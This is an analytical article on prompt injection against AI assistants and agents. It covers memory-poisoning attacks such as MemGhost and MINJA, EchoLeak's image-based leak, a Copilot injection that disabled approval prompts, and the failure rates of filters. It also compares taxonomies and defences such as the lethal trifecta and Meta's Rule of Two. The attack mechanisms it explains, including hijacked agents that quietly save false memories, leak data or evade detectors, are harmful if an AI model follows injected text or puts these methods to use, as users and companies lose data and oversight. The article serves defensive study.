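Replacing OpenClaw's memory files with a database searched by meaning did not help, and MemGhost still succeeded 85.7% of the time in the background. The way the model replied made more difference, because an agent that works quietly is pleasant to use but makes attacks harder to notice. When the user had asked for the mail, MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases, but it tended to include its reasoning in its replies, so only 21.4% of the attacks stayed hidden.

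Antipov (2026) reports in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* that OpenClaw's developers objected to the set-up. They recommend giving untrusted mail to a separate agent that has no access to memory, files or commands and passes only a summary to the main agent. The researchers did not test this arrangement. The developers also cited a public challenge in which thousands of emails had failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Antipov notes that the challenge tested data theft, not the planting of memories.

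The test emails started in the inbox, so the rates do not account for emails that a spam filter would have stopped. The researchers also did not track the false memories over weeks of use.

### Memory shared between users

In MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, the attacker only sends queries to the agent and needs no email or web page. The agent stores material from these exchanges and may retrieve it in a later task. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, also reports that users without special privileges can poison an agent's memory this way.

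Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that such attacks assume the attacker is a legitimate user of the agent. To harm anyone else, the attacker also needs an agent that uses the same memory for several people. A company's support agent might share memory this way, but a personal assistant normally would not. Where memory is shared, direct injection is no longer a mild risk, because text typed by one user can change the answers another receives.

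An attack's success also depends on how many genuine records the memory holds. As in RAG, a planted record competes with genuine ones on the same subject, so an attack will look stronger when the memory is nearly empty than when the agent has served many people for months. A success rate for MINJA is therefore hard to interpret without the number of genuine records in the test.

### Protecting memory

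Existing defenses do poorly against stored injections. Xie and colleagues tested four filters, none of which detected more than 14.8% of attacks in the first session or 36.2% when the text returned in the second. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that one detector missed 91.6% of MemGhost's emails. Another, which reviewed everything the agent did, missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the Claude Code SDK. Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, saved the false memory 49.1% of the time.

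**Approval of writes** means asking the user before the agent saves anything. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend this for sensitive memories, and Antipov reports that OpenClaw is considering it for information from outside sources. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not test approval, but they did test having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. With that request, MemGhost's success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% on the Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

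The agents still saved the false memory in 67.9% and 33.9% of these cases, though asking for a report gave the user a chance to notice and undo the attack. Ordinary code could block every write until the user approved it, but the user would still have to recognise a false memory in the request.

**Recording where a memory came from** would make that easier. A note that the employee prefers a certain travel agency looks harmless until the employee sees that it came from a stranger's email. Software could also use the record to limit what a memory can do. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a trial without such a limit. An agent saved an attacker's rule alongside genuine information and later followed the rule by secretly copying an outsider into an email. ZoneClaw lets an agent remember such a rule but does not let the rule authorise an action, so the defence does not depend on recognising the attack.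 It can still interfere with ordinary work, and in another example it worked as designed but the agent failed to complete the user's task.

**Expiry** would delete memories after a set time unless the user renewed them. Microsoft similarly advises people to clear their assistant's memory periodically, especially after clicking a questionable link. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested expiry. Expiry would shorten an attack like Rehberger's, but that attack began leaking messages immediately. The user would also lose useful memories.

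**Review by the user** is already possible in many products. Rehberger and Microsoft both recommend checking saved memories and deleting suspicious ones. This works best when the memory is a short list. ChatGPT's newer memory draws on more sources, and OpenAI says the memory summary and the sources shown under an answer may each leave out something that influenced the answer. ChatGPT may also keep a saved memory after the user deletes the chat it came from. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues assume that most people won't routinely inspect what their agents have stored, which seems realistic for software that adds notes every day.

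Users can also keep risky material out of memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create or update memories, so a user could open an unfamiliar page in one. Choosing the unpersonalised option also prevents the chat from using existing memories. The chat would need to stay unsaved, because saving it turns it into a regular chat. Temporary chats do not help with an agent that checks mail in the background, because the agent reads each message before the user can decide how to handle it.

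## Where the six categories overlap, and how other taxonomies divide the field

An email that plants a false memory in a personal agent belongs to three categories. It is indirect because a stranger wrote it, agentic because it makes the agent use a tool to save text, and a case of memory persistence because the saved text affects later sessions. Such overlaps are common because the six categories are based on four different questions.

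### Four questions about one attack

- **Who placed the text?** The attacker is either the user (direct injection) or someone else (indirect injection).
- **In what medium did it arrive?** If it arrived as an image, sound or video, the injection is multimodal.
- **Where was it stored?** It may have waited in a searchable document store (RAG poisoning) or in the assistant's own memory (memory persistence).
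- **What can it cause?** If it can change which tools the model calls, the injection is agentic.

Of the six categories, only direct and indirect injection are mutually exclusive. Every attack is one or the other and can also fall into any, all or none of the remaining four categories, so there are 2 × 2⁴ = 32 possible combinations. EchoLeak and Rehberger's 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory illustrate how the labels apply.

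| Question | EchoLeak | Attack on ChatGPT's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who placed the text? | A stranger, by email (indirect) | The owner of a web page (indirect) |
| In what medium? | Text | Text |
| Where was it stored? | In a mailbox that Copilot searched (RAG poisoning) | In ChatGPT's long-term memory (memory persistence) |
| What could it cause? | An answer that leaked data when displayed | A tool call that saved the memory (agentic), then answers that leaked each chat |

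EchoLeak's instructions arrived as text, so it wasn't multimodal, even though an image URL carried the data out. It wasn't agentic in the strict sense either, because Copilot only wrote an answer. A developer who thinks only agents can leak data would overlook this kind of attack.

For the attack on ChatGPT, the answer to the last question changes between sessions. In the first session, text from the browsing tool made ChatGPT misuse its memory tool, which fits the definition of cross-plugin injection. In later sessions, the attack only required ChatGPT to write answers.

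Even the split between direct and indirect injection can depend on the session. In MINJA, the attack on shared memory, the attacker's query is a direct injection when the attacker types it. It becomes indirect when the agent later retrieves it for another user, because the text then comes from a third party.

### Sorting by aim, tactic or stage

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of dataset labels from 2022 to 2026 and recorded what each one sorts by. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities. This suits risk assessment because an organisation can start from a harm it fears and ask how much access an attacker would need to cause it. EchoLeak, for example, would count as theft of private data by someone who could only send an email.

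MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point) and technique (how they do it). The catalogue also has case studies, including one on the Slack AI attack. It is most useful for recording incidents in terms that other security teams will recognise.

A kill chain is a list of the steps an attacker has to complete, and defenders use it to find places to interrupt an attack. The promptware kill chain, which Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi published in 2026, has seven stages and treats a prompt injection as the start of a longer attack that resembles malware. The attack on ChatGPT's memory shows why listing the steps is useful. OpenAI could have stopped it when the model read the page, when the model saved the memory or when the app loaded the image, but it blocked only the image.

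### OWASP's two lists

OWASP ranks risks for people who build and secure software, and its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the vulnerability as user prompts changing a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways". It divides prompt injection into direct and indirect kinds, either of which can be accidental. In one example, an employer's job description includes an instruction meant to identify AI-written applications, and an applicant who uses a model to improve their CV unknowingly triggers it. The six categories all require an attacker, so none of them covers this case.

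The entry's nine examples mix several criteria. Some differ in who placed the text, one involves an image, and another involves a poisoned RAG document. Three concern wording, such as splitting an instruction into pieces or writing it in another language.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing agents, the new entry lists retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, the model's intermediate reasoning and persistent memory as possible sources of injected text. It also lists three product features that make injection worse: a shared context for trusted and untrusted text, persistent memory, and the ability to act. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) similarly lists the additions as attacks across media, memory persistence and the wider damage agents can do.

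Memory is the clearest addition, since the 2025 entry did not mention it. Respan and Invicti overstate how new attacks across media are. The 2025 entry already warned about them and about instructions hidden in images, though it did not mention audio. It also said that the severity of an attack depends on how much the model can do, and listed running commands in connected systems as a possible result. The 2026 edition therefore gives agents more prominence but does not introduce them.

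OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Respan explains that the older list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that has tools and memory and acts on other systems. Many incidents don't fit squarely within either list, and OWASP recommends reading both.

RAG poisoning, one of the six categories, falls under several entries across these lists. Prompt Injection covers planted instructions, Data and Model Poisoning covers corrupted data used for retrieval, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers attacks on the search itself, many of which work without any instruction in the retrieved text. The agentic list has Memory and Context Poisoning, which PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* describes as including both poisoned document stores and corrupted long-term memory.

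It makes sense to treat stores and memory together because, as OWASP explains, the entry is about untrusted input that an agent carries forward, which can happen through either. But in RAG poisoning the attacker usually puts a document in the store, whereas in memory persistence the agent itself usually saves the attacker's text. A company would control the first by restricting who can add documents and the second by restricting what the agent can save. OWASP's separate entry for weaknesses in search is an improvement on the six-way list, which puts planted falsehoods and planted instructions under one name although they need different defences.

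OWASP also has an entry for Excessive Agency, which covers harmful actions whatever caused the model to misbehave. It corresponds to what an injection can cause. The entry's number changed from LLM06 to LLM03 in the new edition, and LLM06 now refers to uncontrolled use of computing resources, so citations by entry number also need the year.

### Delivery, modality and propagation

Maloyan and Namiot classify attacks on coding assistants by delivery, modality and propagation. Delivery can be direct, indirect or through a protocol such as MCP. Modality can be text, images and sound, or "semantic", which means the attack exploits the model's understanding of code. Propagation can be single-shot, persistent or viral. They acknowledge that an attack can span several categories, and intend the scheme to describe an attack's components.

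The scheme classifies tool poisoning as a separate kind of delivery, while the six-way list treats it as indirect and agentic. The six-way treatment is defensible. Damianakis and Psounis rank tool definitions highly, but they give descriptions supplied through MCP no authority, the same as web pages, because the protocol specifies that software should treat them as untrusted by default.

Propagation is the scheme's most useful part. It covers attacks that spread between projects or agents, which the six-way list does not. It also classifies CVE-2025-53773 more clearly. This flaw let injected text turn off GitHub Copilot's approval step, after which any later injection could run commands without the user's confirmation, even if someone had deleted the original text. The six-way list defines memory persistence as the survival of injected text, so it is unclear whether this attack qualifies.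 Maloyan and Namiot count the changed setting as persistence, so a developer using their scheme would know to restore the setting as well as delete the text.

Establishing persistence can also be harder than stealing data. Maloyan and Namiot report a test called AIShellJack, which used 314 different malicious instructions in the rules files that coding assistants read. Attempts to steal data succeeded most often (84%), and attempts to establish persistence least often (41%). The total for their own catalogue is less reliable, since the paper gives 42 attack techniques in its abstract and 31 in its introduction.

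### PIAtlas and the wording of attacks

Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts attacks by how the injected text is built to make a model comply. They argue that an attacker can move a text from an email to a web page, or change what it requests, and still use the same trick. They therefore leave out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording.

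PIAtlas derives its six classes by starting with a fixed request, such as sending meeting notes to an outsider, and identifying what else in the text an attacker could change. In its simplified account, a model reads the text, decides where it came from, recognises and ranks the instruction, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in its situation, and chooses a form for its response. An attacker can interfere with each of these six steps, and each step corresponds to one class.

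| PIAtlas class | What the attacker changes | Typical form | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A plain command or one that cancels earlier instructions | Training a model to rank instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Text laid out like a system message or tool result | Keeping data structurally separate |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | Encoded, translated or reworded text | Decoding text before checking it |
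| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim of authority or urgency | Checking authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A fictional world or an assigned role | Training across different scenarios |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A fixed format or a ban on refusing | Checking the model's output |

These classes are unrelated to the six categories of direct, indirect, multimodal, RAG, agentic and memory attacks, and the matching number is a coincidence. A typed message, a poisoned document and a planted memory could all use instruction manipulation. Damianakis and Psounis regard tool poisoning and memory poisoning as new channels for familiar constructions. PIAtlas does not cover altered images and recordings that contain no readable instruction.

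PIAtlas is most useful for checking what a test leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 4,663 attack texts from 13 existing tests. Nearly all used instruction manipulation, and the median text combined two classes. InjecAgent covered two of the six classes, AgentDojo and AgentDyn covered four, and none of the three used scenario framing. A good score on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attacks that use the missing classes.

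The researchers also labelled 4,000 texts from the LLMail-Inject email contest, where people had to get past working defences. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of these texts, compared with 5% of the texts from the existing tests. Structural spoofing appeared in 76%, compared with 35%, and social engineering in 67%, compared with 29%. These figures come from a single contest, and most entries failed, so they show what attackers tried more than what worked.

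Damianakis and Psounis found that none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes needed a seventh class. This is weaker evidence that six classes are enough than it first appears, because they assigned only 779 of those categories to their classes. They judged that the other 709 described something other than construction, such as delivery or goals, and a different judgement might have produced another class. They accept that six is a working approximation and set out conditions for adding or merging classes.

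Another experiment tested whether texts with the same construction resemble one another. A model instructed to focus on construction converted texts from existing tests into vectors, and similar vectors were grouped without using the labels. Agreement between the groups and the PIAtlas labels was about halfway between chance and perfect. However, pairs of texts that used the same technique but came from different tests were in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. Each test's writing style still strongly affected the grouping, so the experiment only partly supports the idea that construction divides attacks into natural groups.

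The model's labels closely matched a human check of 300 texts. The paper's first author did the check, so the result shows that the model applied the definitions as their inventor would, but not that other researchers would agree.

Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents, and none needed more than three classes. EchoLeak combined instruction manipulation with social engineering, since its email addressed a human reader and used compliance as an excuse for secrecy. The attacker in the Slack AI incident combined an instruction with a fake error message. The main attack on GitHub Copilot needed only a plain instruction, and it was severe because Copilot could change its own settings.

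The researchers acknowledge that delivery, not construction, was decisive in many of these incidents, as with a hidden comment or an image address that carried data away. PIAtlas can help explain why a model obeyed a text, but it explains little about how the text reached the model or how much damage followed.

### When the six-way list is worth its overlaps

Developers can also use the six-way list to work out which attacks their product is exposed to, because its categories follow product features. An attacker can use a text box for direct injection and outside content for indirect injection. Image or audio input, a searchable document store, tools and long-term memory each expose the product to one of the other four categories. Developers can't use PIAtlas this way, because an attacker could try all six of its constructions on any product that uses a language model.

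Suppose a public library has a chatbot that answers questions from pages only librarians can edit. It accepts typed questions and has no tools or memory. Outsiders can attack it only by direct injection, unless a user pastes in someone else's text. If the library adds readers' book reviews to the searchable pages, indirect injection and RAG poisoning become possible. A tool for reserving books would add the risk of agentic injection. The staff can use each planned feature to work out what they need to test before releasing it.

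For this purpose, the overlaps do little harm. At worst, a developer tests the same attack under two headings, which is less serious than skipping image input because the text filter did well. The list is still incomplete as a security review because it covers how injections enter a system but not how data leaves it. A team using it to check Copilot might have tested incoming email without noticing that a displayed image could send data to an attacker. Tool descriptions and replies from other agents are also easy to forget because they have no category of their own.

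Overlaps cause more trouble when someone counts incidents. An analyst who has to choose one category for each incident could count EchoLeak as either indirect injection or RAG poisoning, so the totals would depend partly on the analyst's habits. Recording the answers to all four questions avoids this.

The overlap also makes the categories hard to rank by risk. Most published agentic attacks are indirect too, so ranking those two categories means comparing what an attack causes with how the attacker's text reaches the assistant. A fairer comparison would keep the text, its medium and its storage the same and vary only what the assistant can do.

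## Why agentic and cross-plugin injection is ranked most dangerous

The same malicious email can do more harm when an office assistant has more capabilities, even if the attacker has no more skill or access. If the assistant can write only plain text, the worst the email can do is spoil a summary. If its answers can also display images, the email could leak whatever is in the assistant's context, as EchoLeak did. If the assistant can also search files and send messages, the email could make it find the payroll file and send it to the attacker.

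The basic argument for ranking agentic and cross-plugin injection first is that tools greatly increase the damage an attack can do without making it much harder to attempt. The ranking is a judgement, since the six categories are an unofficial list and OWASP, which does rank risks, uses different headings.

### Six categories and five questions

The table compares the categories using the office assistant as an example. The basic version can read mail, view images and search files, but can only write answers. To keep the categories separate, the assistant has tools only in the agentic row and long-term memory only in the last row. "High" always means worse for the company. The ratings are judgements based on published cases and tests, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

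| Category | How easily an attacker gets access | How many people one attempt can reach | What the hijacked assistant can do | How long the effect lasts | How hard it is to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Low: the attacker needs an employee's account | Low: the answer goes only to the attacker | Low: the file server still enforces the employee's permissions | Low: the next conversation starts clean | Low: the company can log the messages under the attacker's name |
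| Indirect | High: anyone can email an employee | Medium: an email reaches its recipients, a web page everyone who asks about it | Medium: it can mislead the reader, or leak data if answers load images | Low: the text must be in the context to work | Medium: the employee may not see the text, but the email remains as evidence |
| Multimodal | Medium: writing on a picture is easy, but altering pixels or sound takes technical work | Medium: it reaches whoever receives the picture or recording | Medium: it can cause the same false answers and leaks as text | Low: the image or recording must be in the context | High: people may not perceive it, and text filters can miss it |
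| RAG poisoning | Medium: outsiders can seldom add company files, but some stores include reviews or support tickets | High: it reaches everyone whose question retrieves the document | Medium: it can give false answers about company policy or leak data | High: it lasts until someone removes the document | Medium: an answer may cite the document, but the document can look ordinary |
| Agentic and cross-plugin | High: one email may be enough | Medium: it starts with one employee but can spread if other agents read what this one writes | High: it can search, send or change whatever its tools allow | Medium: the task soon ends, but nobody can recall a stolen file | High: the tools work normally, and the employee may see only the final answer |
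| Memory persistence | Medium: an email can start it, but the assistant must save the text and later follow it | Low: it affects one employee unless others share the memory | Medium: it can bias many later answers | High: it lasts until someone deletes the memory | High: the saved text can look like the employee's own preference |

Agentic injection has the most "high" ratings, but counting them would treat all five questions as equally important. It exceeds every other category only on what the hijacked assistant can do. Indirect injection is just as easy to attempt, RAG poisoning can reach more people, and a planted memory usually lasts longer. Ranking agentic injection first therefore depends on how much weight the assistant's power deserves.

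A simple formula helps to show why it deserves a lot:

expected harm = N × p × H

Here N is the number of times a model reads the injected text, p is the average chance that it succeeds, and H is the average harm when it does. Giving the model tools mainly increases H. Suppose a corrupted summary costs the company £10 and a stolen payroll file costs £100,000. Even if the theft succeeds only a hundredth as often, its expected cost per reading is a hundred times greater.

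The number of people an attack reaches can reverse that result. If a thousand employees retrieve a poisoned document that succeeds as often as the spoiled summary and costs £10 each time it does, its expected cost is ten times that of a single attempt to steal the payroll file. These figures are invented, but they show that agentic injection ranks first only when the possible harm from the agent's actions is large enough to outweigh differences in how many people each attack reaches and how often it succeeds.

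### What tools add

A person who reads a false summary can check it before acting, but an agent may act before anyone sees the result. ReversingLabs, a software security company, collected specialists' reactions to OWASP's 2026 list, including one from Pete Pickerill of the database company Liquibase. He says a manipulated chatbot can give an embarrassing response, while a manipulated agent can take a harmful action. This slightly understates what chatbots can do, since the EchoLeak and Slack AI attacks could leak data through a chatbot's answers. The contrast is clearer for making payments, deleting files and running commands, which an answer alone cannot do.

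The permissions of separate tools also combine, since one tool could deliver an injection and another could act on it. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1) such ordered pairs, or 20 for five tools and 380 for twenty. Most pairs are probably harmless, but a developer who tests each tool separately doesn't test any of them. Attacks can also use longer chains of tools, or a single tool that both reads outside text and acts on private data.

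Each tool that returns outside text gives an attacker another place to put an injection. If the company connects the office assistant to a calendar, strangers may be able to reach it through meeting invitations as well as email. Invicti makes the same point about MCP servers, each of which gives the model more to read. A new tool can therefore make an attack more likely and more harmful.

The attack may be hard to distinguish from ordinary work afterwards. The assistant's log would show a file search and a message sent through the employee's account, which it might do every day for good reasons. To find the cause, an investigator would need a record of what the assistant had read before each call. Invariant Labs' experiment with the email tool showed that a list of the calls alone may not be enough.

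Agentic attacks are often hard to notice in time to stop them, but they aren't always hard to reconstruct afterward. A sent message or changed file leaves evidence that a slanted answer might not, and someone might notice an unfamiliar recipient.

### Tools that are safe apart and unsafe together

Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

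- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

Suppose an agent's only tool searches company files that only trusted employees can write. The agent can read private data, but an outsider can't give it instructions or receive the results. Another agent can only open web pages. A malicious page might hijack it and could send data out through the addresses it requests, but this agent can't read company files.

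If the company gives both tools to one agent, a page can make the agent search the files and put what it finds in the next web address it opens. Neither tool has changed or malfunctioned. Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT combined a web reader with access to Gmail in the same way.

The example depends on some assumptions. If outsiders can add documents to the company's files, the file search also provides untrusted content. If the user has discussed something confidential with the web agent, the conversation is private data. A developer therefore has to check everything that enters the context and every way data can leave it, as well as the names of the tools.

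Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, even if the model still follows injected instructions. Willison recommends avoiding the combination because he does not trust filters to catch every attack. He points out that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can keep looking for the remaining 5%.

The trifecta covers data theft but not all the harm an agent can do. The vending-machine agent that OpenAI's automated attacker hijacked, for example, changed prices and cancelled an order without sending anyone private data.

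### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta published a broader guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, inspired by the lethal trifecta and by a security rule for the Chromium browser. It considers whether an agent can do each of the following:

- **A:** process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, an order or an account. Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session. If it needs all three and cannot start a new session with a fresh context, it should be supervised, such as by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

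The office assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' email, searches company files and sends messages. The company could remove one in several ways:

1. It could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages and files from trusted employees. The assistant would no longer help with customers' email.
2. It could remove B by handling outside mail in a separate session, with no access to the company's files or other sensitive systems. The assistant could not use those files to answer a customer.
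3. It could restrict C by letting the assistant prepare a message but requiring the employee to approve the recipient and contents before ordinary code sends it. The employee would have to read each message carefully.

The third option is probably the most practical for correspondence, but only if the company blocks every other way for data to leave. EchoLeak sent data out through a displayed image, so a developer who considered only Copilot's tools could have concluded that Copilot lacked property C.

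The rule also covers the vending-machine agent, which read customers' messages, controlled a sensitive system and could change prices and orders. Willison objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and changes things can do harm without seeing private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B could change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

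The reply resolves much of the objection, but developers still have to decide which systems are sensitive. They might overlook a public noticeboard, for example, even though an agent could post a false safety warning there.

Long-term memory causes another difficulty because the rule applies to sessions. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's email in a session with no access to company files, but saves an instruction from it. A later session might have access to files and messages but no new outside content, so it appears to have only B and C, yet the saved memory brings in the stranger's text. Unless developers treat such memories as untrustworthy input, a new session would not provide the separation that Meta intends.

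### When another category may be worse

Memory persistence can do more harm than a single agentic attack because its effects continue in later conversations. An agent might send one confidential file to an attacker, while the memory Rehberger planted in ChatGPT could have leaked every new conversation until someone removed it or OpenAI blocked the leak. Even small effects can add up if a false memory influences a person's investment decisions for months. Memory persistence could reasonably rank first for an assistant with long-term memory and few other abilities.

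When an assistant has both memory and powerful tools, the two categories are hard to separate, because a planted memory could influence which files it opens or whom it emails. The attack can then continue for as long as the memory lasts, doing whatever damage the tools allow each time. An agent with both therefore deserves more concern than an agent with only one.

Indirect injection could also be ranked first, because most published agent attacks begin with it. A reliable way to stop outsiders' text from acting as instructions would prevent most of those attacks, and would also protect chatbots from false summaries and leaks. Agentic injection ranks first because its consequences are the worst, but the ranking doesn't mean companies should ignore how the text gets in. Since no known defence reliably stops every injection, companies also need to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

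The agentic label can also be a poor guide to risk when permissions are narrow. An agent that can only reserve meeting rooms is less dangerous than a chatbot that searches a law firm's confidential files and incoming email, if the chatbot's answers load outside images. The chatbot does not choose or call tools, but it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A hijacked booking agent could disrupt people's schedules, while the chatbot could expose a client's case.

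Weak separation between customers can also make a search system dangerous. SC Media warns, in an article produced with OWASP, that when several customers share a system, an attacker may be able to infer information about another customer's documents even if the login checks work. This doesn't necessarily require prompt injection, but it is another reason not to assume a system is low-risk just because it only answers questions.

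Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, argues in ReversingLabs' article that companies should restrict what an agent's credentials let it access. If a fooled agent can access only one record instead of a whole database, he says, a breach becomes "a log entry". That understates the harm if the record is someone's medical history, but the principle is sound. The ranking applies most clearly to agents with broad permissions, and a company can make its own agent an exception by reducing those permissions.

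### What OWASP's incident data show

OWASP's 2026 list provides the largest comparison so far of experts' rankings with recorded incidents. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to ReversingLabs. Its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. OWASP based three-quarters of the final ranking on practitioners' votes and one-quarter on the incident data, because the project leaders did not want one unusual year of records to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

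Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. Its first place in the published list therefore comes from the vote, without independent support from the data.

OWASP explains the difference as a "defense effect". Companies work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases, and the count "understates the risk". This is plausible, because the number of successful attacks on a well-defended system doesn't measure the danger to an undefended one. But a low count could also mean that few criminals are trying. Searches of the web have found mostly crude or harmless injections, which fits that explanation too. To tell the two explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many serious attempts companies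 had blocked.

Invicti says that low incident counts mean the defences are working, but the counts alone can't show this. Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect injections. His claim needs more evidence, because leading models have become much harder to hijack in published tests, although those tests don't cover everything a real attacker might try.

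Excessive Agency, OWASP's entry for harmful actions by models with too much power or autonomy, rose from sixth place to third. In a statement released by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the vote and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Invicti agrees, though it also describes Sensitive Information Disclosure, which stayed second, as the one entry where the vote and the record fully match.

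The agreement on Excessive Agency supports the claim that powerful agents cause real harm. It is weaker evidence about agentic injection, because the entry also covers actions caused by a model's own mistake or an ambiguous request. For example, an agent deleting the wrong files could count as an incident of excessive agency even if no attacker was involved. The entry's high rank therefore doesn't show how many incidents began with injected text.

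Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the reverse of prompt injection. It finished seventh. In an example from Invicti, an assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer wastes hours investigating it. If another agent acted on the report, it could make a harmful change. A company that protects its agents only against attackers would miss this risk.

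### How the record could be biased

Public databases probably miss some injections because companies don't always publish an advisory, as with Guan's attacks on three coding agents. Victims may also fail to notice an attack, especially if the assistant doesn't cite the malicious document or a saved instruction takes effect weeks later.

Some prompt injections may be recorded in the data under other categories. A victim is likely to report the result, such as a leaked file or an unauthorised payment, without knowing what text caused it. If classifiers put such an incident only under Sensitive Information Disclosure or Excessive Agency, the count for prompt injection will be too low. Such an undercount could help explain why the vote and the data agree better on those two entries, which describe visible outcomes, than on prompt injection.

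Other biases could make the record look worse than reality. Vulnerability databases include flaws that researchers found and companies fixed before anyone was harmed. Their entries also range from products with millions of users to programs that hardly anyone runs. A dramatic mistake by an agent is more likely to attract attention than a quiet theft, which could raise the count for excessive agency relative to injection.

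The people interpreting the figures also have commercial interests. Wilson is the chief AI officer of Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*), and Zenity and Invicti also sell security products. Their conclusions may still be right, but these interests are a reason to distinguish the recorded incidents from their explanations of why some incidents are missing.

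Wilson's practical advice depends less on the exact counts. He recommends read-only tools where possible, access limited to the user's own permissions, checks outside the model, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. These measures would limit damage from ordinary mistakes as well as injections.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high rank of Excessive Agency in ReversingLabs' article. He argues that an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, and that restricting it further could leave a company less secure. This may be a good reason to let a maintenance agent change code in an isolated copy of a system, but it is a weaker one for letting an agent that reads strangers' messages change the live system without approval, because an attacker who hijacks the agent would gain the same freedom.
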